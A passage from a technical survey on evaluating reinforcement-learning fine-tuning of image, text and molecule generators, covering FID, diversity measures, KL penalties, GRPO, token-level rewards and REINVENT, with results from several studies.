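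How well Fréchet distance measures fidelity also depends on the features used to compute it. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to minimise this distance directly. By FID, the best generator's pictures were closer to ImageNet's training images (0.72) than real photographs from the validation set are (1.68). Yet when people compared real photographs with pictures from the study's most popular generator, which had an FID of 0.77, they chose the real ones more often. Minimising the distance in the features of a newer network, SigLIP, raised one generator's FID from 3.31 to 7.71. However, Yang and colleagues judged that models trained on newer features drew objects with better structure than a version trained to an FID of 0.81.

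The alternative from Yang and colleagues divides the distance in each of six feature networks by the distance for real validation images, then averages the six ratios. Real validation images therefore score 1, and the best generator at 256 pixels scores 1.89. The measure still depends on means and covariances, and they say it does not replace human evaluation.

The choice of reference set can determine whether FID improves or worsens. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally produced better images, as measured by ImageReward. FID also improved when the reference was a set of faces, but it worsened when the reference was ImageNet or COCO, a varied collection of everyday scenes. To explain the difference, they measured precision, the share of generated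 images that fall near real ones in feature space, and recall, the share of real images that have generated ones nearby. On CelebA-HQ, a set of faces, FID followed precision almost perfectly and was unrelated to recall. On ImageNet, recall explained 95% of the variation in FID. So with a varied reference, FID mostly reflects how well the generated images cover the reference set, and better individual images may not improve it.

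FID can miss a conditional generator's loss of variety within each prompt. Lee and Pak made one image for each image in the reference set, as is common. In such a test, a model that draws the same picture for a prompt whatever the random seed can still score well, because the different prompts supply enough variety. If researchers use the source model's outputs as the reference instead of real images, FID also counts the change that control requires, because a model that now always draws three apples will differ from a source model that rarely did.

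FID can still detect large drifts, but it is a poor target for optimisation. *AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised the sampling settings of a fixed image generator and tried FID as the objective. FID fell to 2.56, but the pictures looked bad. When a model of human preference replaced FID as the objective, the pictures looked better but converged on one style.

### Diversity

An average of single-image scores does not measure variety. Four different pictures that score 3, 4, 4 and 5 have the same average as four copies of one picture that scores 4. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes much of the sameness that GRPO produces to rewards that don't measure variety.

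To measure diversity, researchers generate several images for one prompt from different random seeds, compute a distance between every pair, and average:

diversity = average over pairs i < j of [1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))]

Here f(x) is a vector of features from a network such as CLIP or DINOv2, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Identical images give 0. A set of 32 images has 496 pairs. Because each network is sensitive to different things, *It's Never Too Late* (2026), a paper on restoring variety to trained diffusion models, uses several distances, ranging from a comparison of colour histograms to LPIPS, which adds up differences in the internal features of an image classifier.

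The Vendi score takes the similarities between all the images in a set, computes the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix (scaled to sum to 1), and returns the exponential of their entropy. The score behaves like a count of distinct images: four identical pictures score 1, two pairs of identical pictures score 2, and four pictures with nothing in common score 4. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how image models depict different cultures, cautions that the score depends heavily on how similarity is defined and on the network used to measure it.

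In one experiment in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), GRPO raised the reward of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.17 to 0.74 but made its outputs less diverse. The average pairwise distance fell from 0.65 to 0.38, and the Vendi score fell from 72.7 to 36.2. With a KL penalty, the reward was the same within the error bars and the distance was 0.40, a recovery of only about 9% of the lost distance.

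Some loss of variety is harmless, because diversity measures also count wrong pictures. A model that draws two, three, four or five apples when asked for three is more diverse than one that always draws three. Measuring distance again among correct pictures only shows whether training has removed more than mistakes. If this distance falls, the model has also lost variety that the prompt allowed. According to Zhang and Liu's account of GRPO, rewarding one picture also changes the model so that similar starting noise leads to the same picture, which is a reason to expect some of this loss.

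Quality scores can rise while diversity falls in the same training run. Liu and colleagues trained one model with PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty. Its Aesthetic Score rose from 5.39 to 6.15, DeQA from 4.07 to 4.16 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24, but different seeds began to produce nearly identical images. Judged by quality scores alone, this model would rank well above the one it was trained from.

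Chen's alternative to FID, called ZID, is meant to show the direction of such a change. It compares the similarity among generated images with the similarity among reference images, and the sign of the difference shows whether the generated set is too narrow or too spread out. Chen tested it on image generators by raising the guidance strength, a sampling setting that makes images follow their condition more closely. ZID correctly labelled the high-guidance sets as too narrow, while FID cannot distinguish sets that are too narrow from those that are too spread out.

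### Comparing methods at equal control

Most training methods have a setting that exchanges control for fidelity, such as the KL coefficient β or the number of training steps. A single checkpoint shows one point on that exchange. Here are invented results for two methods, with quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Success rate | Quality, method A | Quality, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
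| 80% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Suppose a paper reports a quality of 3.8 for method A at 90% success and 3.9 for method B at 80%. A has the higher quality at both success rates, since it scores 4.1 at 80% and B scores only 3.4 at 90%. B's reported quality is higher only because B was stopped earlier. The full table also shows that B has the higher quality at 95% success, so no single ranking of the two methods holds at every success rate.

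The fair procedure is to vary the setting, plot the pairs of scores, and compare fidelity where control is equal. Sometimes two runs happen to have equal control. Liu and colleagues' models trained with and without a KL penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, so the difference in DeQA (4.01 with the penalty, 2.77 without) can't come from a difference in control. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) takes a more common shortcut, comparing ImageReward at the checkpoint with the best FID from each training curve. This excludes badly overoptimised checkpoints, but it leaves only one point per method, and those points may differ in fidelity.

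Fidelity should also be measured with a different kind of score from the reward. Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on HPS, a preference score built on CLIP. The Aesthetic Score, which is also built on CLIP, rose with HPS, while the pictures followed their prompts less well. When they trained on an object detector's score instead, detection improved but the preference and quality scores fell. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar overlap between the reward and the quality scores in their PickScore run, where the quality scores did not fall when they removed the KL penalty.

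The choice of test prompts matters as much for measuring fidelity as for measuring control. GenEval's prompts follow templates such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", and a model trained on thousands of them may draw those scenes well but get worse at everything else. Liu and colleagues therefore measured quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts that don't follow these templates.

Small differences between models' scores need error bars to be interpretable. Zhang and Liu gave every model the same random seeds and estimated uncertainty by resampling the prompts, which is the right unit because images for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Under their strict rule, the models trained with and without a KL penalty scored 0.91 ± 0.01 and 0.92 ± 0.02. These scores give no evidence of a difference in control.

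Human comparisons need the same caution. If raters prefer one model in 55% of 200 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so the two models may well be equal. To detect collapse, raters need to see several pictures per prompt from each model at once.

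## Attributes of text and properties of molecules

The exact probability of a finished output is easy to compute for a language model, unlike for a diffusion model that generates pictures. It is also easy to compute for many molecule generators, because they write each molecule as a string of characters in a chemical notation. Work on both text and molecules therefore usually uses the source model's own likelihood as the anchor.

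### Classifiers for control, perplexity for fluency

In two common tasks, a language model must continue a prompt with positive or negative sentiment, or without toxic language such as insults and threats. Researchers measure control as the share of texts that a classifier puts in the requested class. The training reward usually comes from a classifier too, so a fair test needs a different classifier.

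For fluency, most papers report perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · [log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] )

Here q is a separate language model and n is the number of tokens. If q gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A lower perplexity means that the text is easier to predict, which most papers treat as a sign of greater fluency.

Text can be predictable without being good. A stock phrase has lower perplexity than a fresh one. Once a text starts repeating a word, q assigns that word a higher probability, so repetitive text can score well. If q belongs to the same family as the source model, low perplexity may only mean that the text resembles the source model's output. Like other scores of single outputs, perplexity also doesn't measure how similar the texts are to one another.

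Two other scores detect repetition. Distinct-3 is the number of different three-token sequences in a text divided by the total number, so it is low for a text that repeats itself. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases each text shares with the rest of a set, so it is high when a model produces similar texts.

### Scoring every token

Most earlier reinforcement-learning methods for controlled text gave a sentence one score and credited every token with it, as GRPO does. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, instead reward each token for how much it changes the classifier's verdict:

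reward for token i = f( P(c | x₁ … xᵢ) − P(c | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

P(c | …) is the classifier's probability that the text so far has attribute c, and f is a function that squeezes the difference into a fixed range. Suppose the classifier gives "The service was" a 0.5 probability of being positive, "The service was never" 0.3, and "The service was never slow" 0.8. The word "never" lowers the probability by 0.2, and "slow" raises it by 0.5. Scoring each word by its own change is more precise than giving both the same credit, but it undervalues "never", which makes "slow" positive here.

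The idea comes from Bayes' rule. To write only texts with attribute c, a model should multiply the source's probability for each next token by the ratio of the classifier's probability of c with that token to its probability of c without the token. The product of these ratios over the whole text is P(c | text)/P(c), the same tilt that the ideal log-probability reward produces. The actual reward uses a squeezed difference instead of a ratio, so training may not reach the distribution with this tilt.

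Li and colleagues used GPT-2 large as the source model and trained only a small set of added prompt weights. They used a KL penalty and, to guard against errors in the classifier, sorted the rewards into a few intervals and added noise within each. The model can then learn that one word helps much more than another, but not the classifier's finer preferences. When they used the raw scores instead, both accuracy and diversity fell during training.

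They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and scored each one's toxicity with Perspective, an outside service. The table compares their method with plain GPT-2, two other reinforcement-learning methods (PPO and Quark), and GeDi, which adjusts token probabilities during generation without changing the model itself.

| Method | Average highest toxicity in 25 texts | Chance of at least one toxic text | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
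|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| PPO | 0.288 | 13.0% | 18.22 | 0.82 |
| Quark | 0.237 | 11.8% | 17.23 | 0.81 |
| Token-level feedback | 0.206 | 10.5% | 15.45 | 0.80 |

Every method produced text with higher perplexity than plain GPT-2's. But the least toxic of the three trained models also had the lowest perplexity, so better control did not reduce fluency among these models. Distinct-3 fell by about 0.01 with each reduction in toxicity.

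In the sentiment task, the hardest test was to continue a negative prompt positively. Token-level feedback succeeded 69.4% of the time with a perplexity of 17.1, compared with 47.3% and 16.9 for Quark and 43.1% and 18.3 for PPO. A separate classifier from the one used in training judged the results. The difference was smaller in human ratings, which covered a mix of neutral and opposing prompts. Five students gave token-level feedback 8.2 out of 10 for correct sentiment and Quark 8.0, and rated both 7.0 for fluency.

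Li and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. As it rose, fewer texts had the requested sentiment, but fluency improved. A separate bonus for randomness in token choice had much less effect. Unlike lowering the coefficient, using the finer reward improved control by 22 points over Quark at almost the same perplexity.

### Choosing the target distribution first

In all of these runs, the final distribution depends on the reward, the penalty and when training stops. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) instead define the distribution they want first and then train a model to match it.

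The first step is to write the desired property as a constraint on an average. Let φ(x) be 1 if text x has the property and 0 otherwise. Requiring the average of φ to be 1 means every text must have the property, while requiring 0.5 means half of them must. An ordinary reward, which scores each text separately, cannot express the second requirement because it would keep pushing the share towards 100%.

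The second step is to find, among all distributions that satisfy the constraint, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the source. If every text must have the property, this is the filtered model from the apple example. If only a share of them must, the answer is

p(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(λ · φ(x))

where λ is the number that gives the required share. The researchers find it by reweighting a large sample of the source's texts. For example, their source model for biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, λ must be 2.53, which makes every biography of a woman 12.5 times as probable relative to every biography of a man. The proportions within each group stay as they were, and the change costs 0.65 nats.

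The last step is training. The model draws a text x from a proposal distribution q, which is the source model at first, and the update makes x more probable in proportion to

P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the target probability before normalisation. A text that breaks an absolute constraint has weight zero. As training proceeds, the algorithm replaces q with the current model whenever that model is closer to the target. This matters for variety. Under plain reward maximisation, every successful text earns the same reward, however often the model has already written it. Here, a sentence that the model writes too often has a large q and therefore a small weight. In terms of KL divergence, training minimises KL(target ‖ π), the direction that Dymetman later recommended for binary rewards.

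Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with three others on 17 absolute constraints, such as requiring the text to contain the word "Paris", use a word from a list about kitchens, or score as very positive on a classifier. GPT-2 was the source model in each case.

- Plain reward maximisation soon satisfied the constraints, but it moved very far from GPT-2, and its texts became repetitive.
- Using the target probability P(x) as an ordinary reward made the model write a few sentences over and over, because such a reward favours the single most probable text.
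- PPO with a KL penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than the distributional method, but its texts were less diverse and its training was less stable.
- The distributional method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity overall. Its satisfaction rate was still rising, but short of 100%, when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

The difference is clearest in how often the models repeat sentences. Each model generated 10,000 texts under the "very positive" constraint. The model with P(x) as its reward wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" every time. The model with the KL penalty wrote that sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times, together about 80% of its output. Both sentences are grammatical, and a classifier would accept them.

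This collapse was an optimisation failure. With a yes/no reward, the KL-penalised target distribution keeps GPT-2's variety among positive texts, but PPO did not reach that distribution.

The distributional method's texts might be more diverse partly because it controls them slightly less well, since a model that fails more often also stays closer to its source. To check this, the researchers discarded every text that broke its constraint and compared the vocabulary of the rest. The distributional method's texts still had the richest vocabulary.

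Its own shortfall has a different cause. The researchers drew a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing". Because these are direct samples from the filtered model, GPT-2 can be trained on them with supervised learning alone. Yet at the point in training when the model best predicted held-out texts containing the word, only 56% of the texts it generated contained it. Further training raised the share but also made the model memorise its examples. A distribution that always includes the word and otherwise changes GPT-2 as little as possible exists in theory, but GPT-2 could not learn it from these examples. The constraint on biographies was also missed, with about 36% describing women instead of the intended 50%.

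### Learning how strongly to guide

Reinforcement learning can also adjust control without changing the generator's weights. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, work with LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts from a row of masked positions and fills in the words over many steps. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

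guided prediction = prediction without prompt + (1 + γ) · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The predictions are log-probabilities, and γ is the guidance strength. Users normally set γ once for the whole text. Zhou and Van de Cruys train a small separate network to choose γ from 13 values between 0 and 3 at 30 points during generation. They then average many of the network's choices into one schedule per task. LLaDA stays frozen, so only the schedule can change.

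The reward for including ten given keywords was

0.5 · (1 if all ten appear, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · (fluency score)

where the fluency score falls in a straight line from 1 at a perplexity of 1 to 0 at a perplexity of 120. These numbers set an explicit price. One percentage point of success is worth about 1.2 points of perplexity. Above 120 the penalty stops growing, so slightly awkward text and complete nonsense may get the same score.

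The table compares the averaged schedule with the best constant γ for each task.

| Task | Success, constant γ | Success, learned γ | Perplexity, constant γ | Perplexity, learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten keywords | 71.4% | 74.6% | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Shorten a sentence to 40–80% of its length | 76.0% | 92.8% | 301.9 | 205.6 |
| Make a negative sentence positive | 32.8% | 40.2% | 137.2 | 110.1 |
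| Make a positive sentence negative | 99.0% | 99.4% | 184.7 | 145.2 |

Both scores improved in all four tasks. Hand-designed schedules tended to improve one score while worsening the other. For example, when making negative sentences positive, a schedule that strengthened the guidance over time had 38.2% success and a perplexity of 326, while the reverse schedule had 26.0% success and a perplexity of 95. The learned schedules for keywords and length applied the strongest guidance in the early and middle steps. Those for sentiment began with strong guidance and then weakened it.

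The trade-off reappears when the reward weights change. Zhou and Van de Cruys tried three ratios of control to fluency, and a higher ratio gave better control but worse perplexity. The best ratio depended on which score had room to improve. Nearly every attempt to make a positive sentence negative already succeeded, so they gave fluency twice the weight of control there. For the harder change, from negative to positive, they gave control twice the weight of fluency.

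The fluency gains should be treated with caution because GPT-2's perplexity was both the reward and the test metric. The published examples also show that perplexity can be a poor guide to fluency. On the keyword task with 30 sampling steps, a schedule of falling guidance had an average perplexity of 111, but its sample sentence contains long runs of "flooding" and "revealing". The reverse schedule, with rising guidance, had a worse average of 169, but its sample reads as normal English. One sentence per schedule is weak evidence about the averages, but the samples are consistent with the known problem that repetitive text can have low perplexity.

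### REINVENT and the augmented likelihood

A molecule can also be written as a string. In SMILES, a common notation, ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, with the hydrogens left out. A model trained on such strings learns which characters tend to follow which, just as a language model does with words.

REINVENT, a system that researchers at AstraZeneca introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning to steer such a model towards molecules with a desired property. It keeps a frozen copy of the source model, called the prior, and defines an augmented log-likelihood for each molecule x:

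log P_aug(x) = log π_ref(x) + σ · S(x)

S(x) is the property score and σ sets its weight. Training draws molecules from the current model π and reduces the squared difference

(log P_aug(x) − log π(x))²

Suppose the prior gives molecule A a log-probability of −25 and molecule B −30, and their scores are 0.5 and 0.9. With σ = 10, the augmented values are −20 and −21, so the model should still write A about 2.7 times as often as B. With σ = 20, the values are −15 and −12, so it should write B about 20 times as often as A.

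This looks different from a reward with a KL penalty, but it leads to the same update. If the molecules come from the current model, and the gradient treats them as fixed, the average gradient of the loss is

−2 · average of [log π_ref(x) + σ · S(x) − log π(x)] · ∇ log π(x) = −2 · ∇[ σ · (average score) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Reducing the squared difference therefore raises the average score minus 1/σ times the KL divergence, so σ is 1/β and the ideal end point is the tilted distribution. The augmented probabilities do not sum to one, so the loss can't reach zero for every molecule. This does no harm, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, which cancels any constant in the bracket.

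### Hitting a narrow range of solubility

*Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (Ouyang, Lan and Lin, 2026) applies GRPO with a KL penalty to the same kind of problem. The researchers first taught Qwen-3, a general 4-billion-parameter language model, to write molecules from the public collection ZINC250K. They then trained it using GRPO, with groups of 16 molecules and a KL coefficient of 0.2. RDKit, a chemistry program, calculated the rewards.

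One task was to generate molecules with a logP between −2.5 and −2.0. LogP measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. A negative value means that it dissolves more readily in water. The reward was 1 inside the range and shrank to zero a short distance outside it. The table also includes two older methods, LIMO, which searches a compressed representation of molecules, and GCPN, which uses reinforcement learning to build molecules as graphs.

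| Molecules | In the range | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ZINC250K collection | 0.44% | 0.919 |
| Source model, before reinforcement learning | 0.46% | 0.887 |
| Same model, after reinforcement learning | 46.91% | 0.893 |
| LIMO | 10.4% | 0.914 |
| GCPN | 85.5% | 0.392 |

Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of molecules, measured by the small structural fragments they share. The success rate rose a hundredfold while diversity stayed about the same. The trained model succeeded more than four times as often as LIMO, with diversity 0.021 lower. GCPN had a far higher success rate than the trained model, although Ouyang and colleagues write that their model surpassed all earlier methods. But GCPN's molecules were very similar to one another, so the two methods make different trade-offs between control and diversity.

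The size of the KL penalty does not explain why training stopped at a 47% success rate. With a plain yes/no reward, a β of 0.2 multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or 148, which would raise this source model's success rate to 41%. But GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which at least doubles the gap between success and failure and raises the predicted success rate to 99% or more. Longer training might therefore have raised the success rate while reducing diversity by an unknown amount.

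Average similarity is also a weak test for duplicates. Suppose a model generates 10,000 molecules, consisting of 100 different ones repeated 100 times each, and that different molecules have an average diversity of 0.90. Only 1% of pairs are identical, so the diversity score is still 0.89. Uniqueness, the share of valid outputs that remain after removing duplicates, would be 1%. Ouyang and colleagues do not report uniqueness. The rise from 0.887 to 0.893 is also small compared with the effect of the set-up, since the same source model scored 0.847 when they tested it on general molecule generation.

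### Removing duplicates during training

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, guard against duplicates when choosing training examples. They draw many small organic molecules from a diffusion model and train it on the stable ones. Training on every stable molecule would steer the model toward its original distribution restricted to stable molecules, duplicates included. Instead, they keep exactly one copy of each stable molecule in a batch, so each of its N copies has a 1/N probability of being kept.

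Suppose a batch of 100 contains 60 copies of one stable molecule, 10 copies of another, 10 stable molecules that occur once, and 20 unstable ones. The first molecule makes up 75% of the training examples without the rule, but only one of 12 with it. The rule therefore rewards rarity as well as stability, much like dividing the reward for an outcome by that outcome's probability. Anil and colleagues adopted the rule to avoid mode collapse.

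The share of stable molecules rose from 90.5% to 92.6% in the best version, which trains only the first three quarters of the denoising steps and leaves the last quarter to the source model. Training all the steps raised the share to only 90.8%, even with nine times as many samples.

### What a validity check can and can't catch

Molecules are easier to check than text because chemistry has some exact rules. For instance, a carbon atom forms four bonds, and a program can check this for every output with almost no computation. If reinforcement learning starts to produce invalid molecules, the validity rate drops at once. Ouyang and colleagues gave invalid molecules the lowest reward, partly to stop training from collapsing as such molecules accumulated. A program can find duplicates just as easily.

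The validity rules have little to do with whether a molecule is useful or could exist in the form the model gives it. Some notations guarantee validity. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model that writes a simplified form of SELFIES, whose strings are valid by design, so the model's validity score of 100% is largely due to the notation.

Penalised logP, another common target, shows how a model can exploit this gap. It starts from logP and subtracts penalties for large rings and for molecules that are hard to make. A model can raise it by writing long chains of carbon atoms, which are valid but of little use as drugs. After reinforcement learning, the highest-scoring molecule from Ouyang and colleagues reached 31.1, compared with a maximum of 4.5 in the ZINC250K collection. They had replaced the score with its logarithm to discourage degenerate molecules. A logarithm makes large scores less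 dominant but keeps their order, so the longest chain can still score highest. The limit on output length may have been more effective.

When chemists already have a promising molecule and want a better version of it, the reward can combine the target property with similarity to that molecule. The trained model improved penalised logP by 17.5 on average with a minimum similarity of 0.4, but by only 10.6 with a minimum of 0.6. This reward keeps each output near a known example, whereas a KL penalty only keeps the whole distribution near the source.

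Neither anchor detects a molecule whose bonds are correct but whose shape is physically strained. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation*, found that diffusion models often place atoms where large forces still act on them, even in chemically valid molecules. A KL penalty would preserve this fault, because the source model has it too. Their training signal is therefore the force itself:

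√( sum of squared force components over all N atoms / 3N )

This measure is zero for a molecule at rest and grows as its atoms push or pull harder. Calculating the forces accurately with quantum mechanics takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues also use a faster approximation when they need to score many molecules. The approximation makes the reward practical to compute but turns it back into a proxy, which can be wrong about molecules unlike those it was designed for.

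## Object counts, positions and written words in images

The exact likelihood that anchors text and molecule generators isn't available for a diffusion image, because many different noise paths lead to the same picture and its probability is a sum over all of them. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, made one of the first attempts to use a KL penalty here anyway. They charged the model for changes to its individual denoising steps:

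KL between finished images ≤ sum over steps of the average KL between the trained step and the source step

The inequality holds because two models can take different paths to the same picture, so comparing finished pictures can't reveal more difference than comparing whole paths. Each term on the right is easy to compute. Fan and colleagues dropped the part of the gradient that accounts for how an early step changes the penalties at later ones, because it took a lot of computation and training worked without it.

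Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on ImageReward with and without the penalty, using a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". The penalised model scored well on both ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, while the unpenalised one could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 50 images per model for one prompt. The larger runs all used the penalty. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the Aesthetic Score from 5.31 to 5.35. Without an unpenalised run for comparison, it is unclear how much the penalty helped to improve ImageReward without lowering the Aesthetic Score.

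Fan and colleagues also tried the penalty in supervised training on 20,000 images from the source model, where a strong penalty made the pictures look better but significantly lowered ImageReward. They argue that reinforcement learning applies the penalty to new samples from the updated model after every update, while supervised training applies it only to the original images.

### Making a flow sampler random

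Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the source model in most later experiments, is a flow model. It treats a partly noisy image as a mixture of a clean picture x₀ and noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Sampling starts at t = 1, pure noise, and ends at t = 0. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, and the ordinary sampler takes a step of size h against it:

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · v

Given x_t, this step has only one possible result, so policy-gradient training has no better or worse choices to learn from. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues therefore use a random step:

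x_{t−h} = x_t − h · [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v) ] + σ_t · √h · z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. The expression x_t + (1 − t) · v is just the network's estimate of ε, the noise already in the image. So the step removes slightly more of the old noise than usual and puts new noise in its place. For very small steps the two amounts balance, and the images at every noise level have the same distribution as before.

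With larger steps the balance is only approximate. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = 0.7 · √(t/(1 − t)), which is 0.7 at t = 0.5. With ten equal steps (h = 0.1), the step from t = 0.5 cuts the old noise to 0.351 and adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.221, for a total of √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415. The network was trained on a noise level of 0.400 at t = 0.4, where the next step starts. With 40 steps, the total is 0.476 and the trained level is 0.475.

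The mismatch fits what Liu and colleagues saw. Random sampling with 40 steps produced images they couldn't tell from the ordinary sampler's, but 10 steps caused colour drift and blurred detail. They still trained with 10 steps and tested with 40. GRPO only compares images within a group, so poor samples still provide a training signal. Training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, replaced this sampling step with one that adds noise in proportion to the noise already present, and Flow-GRPO learned considerably faster.

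Randomness also makes the KL penalty computable. The trained and source models' steps are Gaussians with the same variance, σ_t²h, and different means μ_θ and μ_ref, so

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²h) = (h/2) · [ σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t ]² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

At t = 0.5 in the ten-step example, the divergence for that step is 0.16 times the squared difference between the two velocity predictions. As in DPOK, the sum of the per-step divergences is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images.

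### Rewards from a detector and a text reader

For counting prompts, the reward follows the rule of the six-flower example, with N for the detector's count and N_ref for the requested number:

r = 1 − |N − N_ref| / N_ref

If the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the model generates three, it gets a reward of 0.75. For prompts about position or colour, the model gets part of the reward for generating the right objects and the rest for getting their arrangement or colour right.

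For written words, the reward is the edit-based score under which OPEM earns 0.75 for OPEN, and it can't fall below zero.

Partial credit matters for GRPO because GRPO learns nothing from a group of images that all get the same score. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and none of the 24 images in a group has four, a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal, but a partial-credit reward still scores an image with three giraffes above one with two. Neither reward measures sharpness, lighting or style, so a smeared image of four recognisable giraffes gets full marks.

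On GenEval, the score for counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95, for position from 0.24 to 0.99, and for giving each of two objects its own colour from 0.52 to 0.86. The gains partly carried over to new cases. A model trained on 60 kinds of object improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 others, and one trained to draw two to four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 when asked for five or six.

### What the KL penalty preserved

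For each of three rewards, Liu and colleagues trained one model with a KL penalty and one without. The penalty coefficient β was 0.004 for the GenEval and text rewards and 0.001 for PickScore. They measured fidelity on DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts written to challenge image models with features such as unusual colours, rare words and long descriptions. Of their metrics, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA, which runs from 1 to 5, use only the image, while ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a newer preference model, also use the prompt.

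| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
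| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval or text rendering lowered all four fidelity scores. The drop in DeQA to 2.77 is large on a five-point scale, and it occurred on prompts unlike those used in training. Hong and colleagues saw a similar drop in quality when they trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, with a detector's score as the reward.

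Adding the penalty left control the same or nearly the same and removed most of the damage. The two preference scores rose above the source model's, which can happen when control improves because these scores depend on the prompt.

The Aesthetic Score is the exception. Under the GenEval reward, the penalty prevented about 95% of the fall in DeQA but only 70% of the fall in the Aesthetic Score, which ended at 5.25, against 5.39 for the source model. The text model shows the same pattern with a smaller drop in the Aesthetic Score, 0.07, which could be noise because Liu and colleagues give no error bars. The drops could also come from following the prompts more closely. Some DrawBench prompts describe odd scenes, and a model that draws them faithfully may produce less attractive pictures than one that ignores part of the prompt. Scoring only the prompts that both models followed correctly would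 separate this effect from a real loss of quality.

The two PickScore models have similar fidelity scores, but the one trained without the penalty ended up producing near-identical pictures. According to Liu and colleagues, the model trained with the penalty still produced varied ones.

### What happened to variety

The evidence for that last claim is a set of example pictures. Liu and colleagues give no numerical measure of diversity for any of the six models. The pictures show that the penalised PickScore model lost less variety than a model that had collapsed, but not how much it lost. The GenEval and text models may have lost variety too, and the table would not show it because every column scores pictures one at a time.

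Experiments on the same source model give reason to suspect that they did. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, GRPO reduced the distance between images, and a KL penalty recovered only about 9% of that loss. McAllister and colleagues reran Flow-GRPO without a penalty, using as the reward either PickScore, a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matches its caption, or both combined. Diversity fell under all three rewards, fastest under PickScore.

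They also found that Flow-GRPO eventually covers some pictures with a grid-like pattern, which fades in and out as training continues. They attribute this to the update rule. Each update reinforces whatever random noise led to a good image, but most of that noise had nothing to do with why the image was good. Only a small part of the update therefore raises the reward, and the rest moves the model in random directions. A reward that only counts flowers doesn't depend on texture, so it doesn't correct random changes to texture.

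Their own method is meant to remove most of this noise. It generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise and moves the model from the worse image towards the better one. It reached a given level of the combined reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 sampling steps, and never produced the grid pattern. But at equal reward, it had lost about as much diversity as Flow-GRPO. So cleaner updates seem to prevent random drift, but they don't seem to stop the model from concentrating on a few kinds of picture.

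### Could early stopping have done the same?

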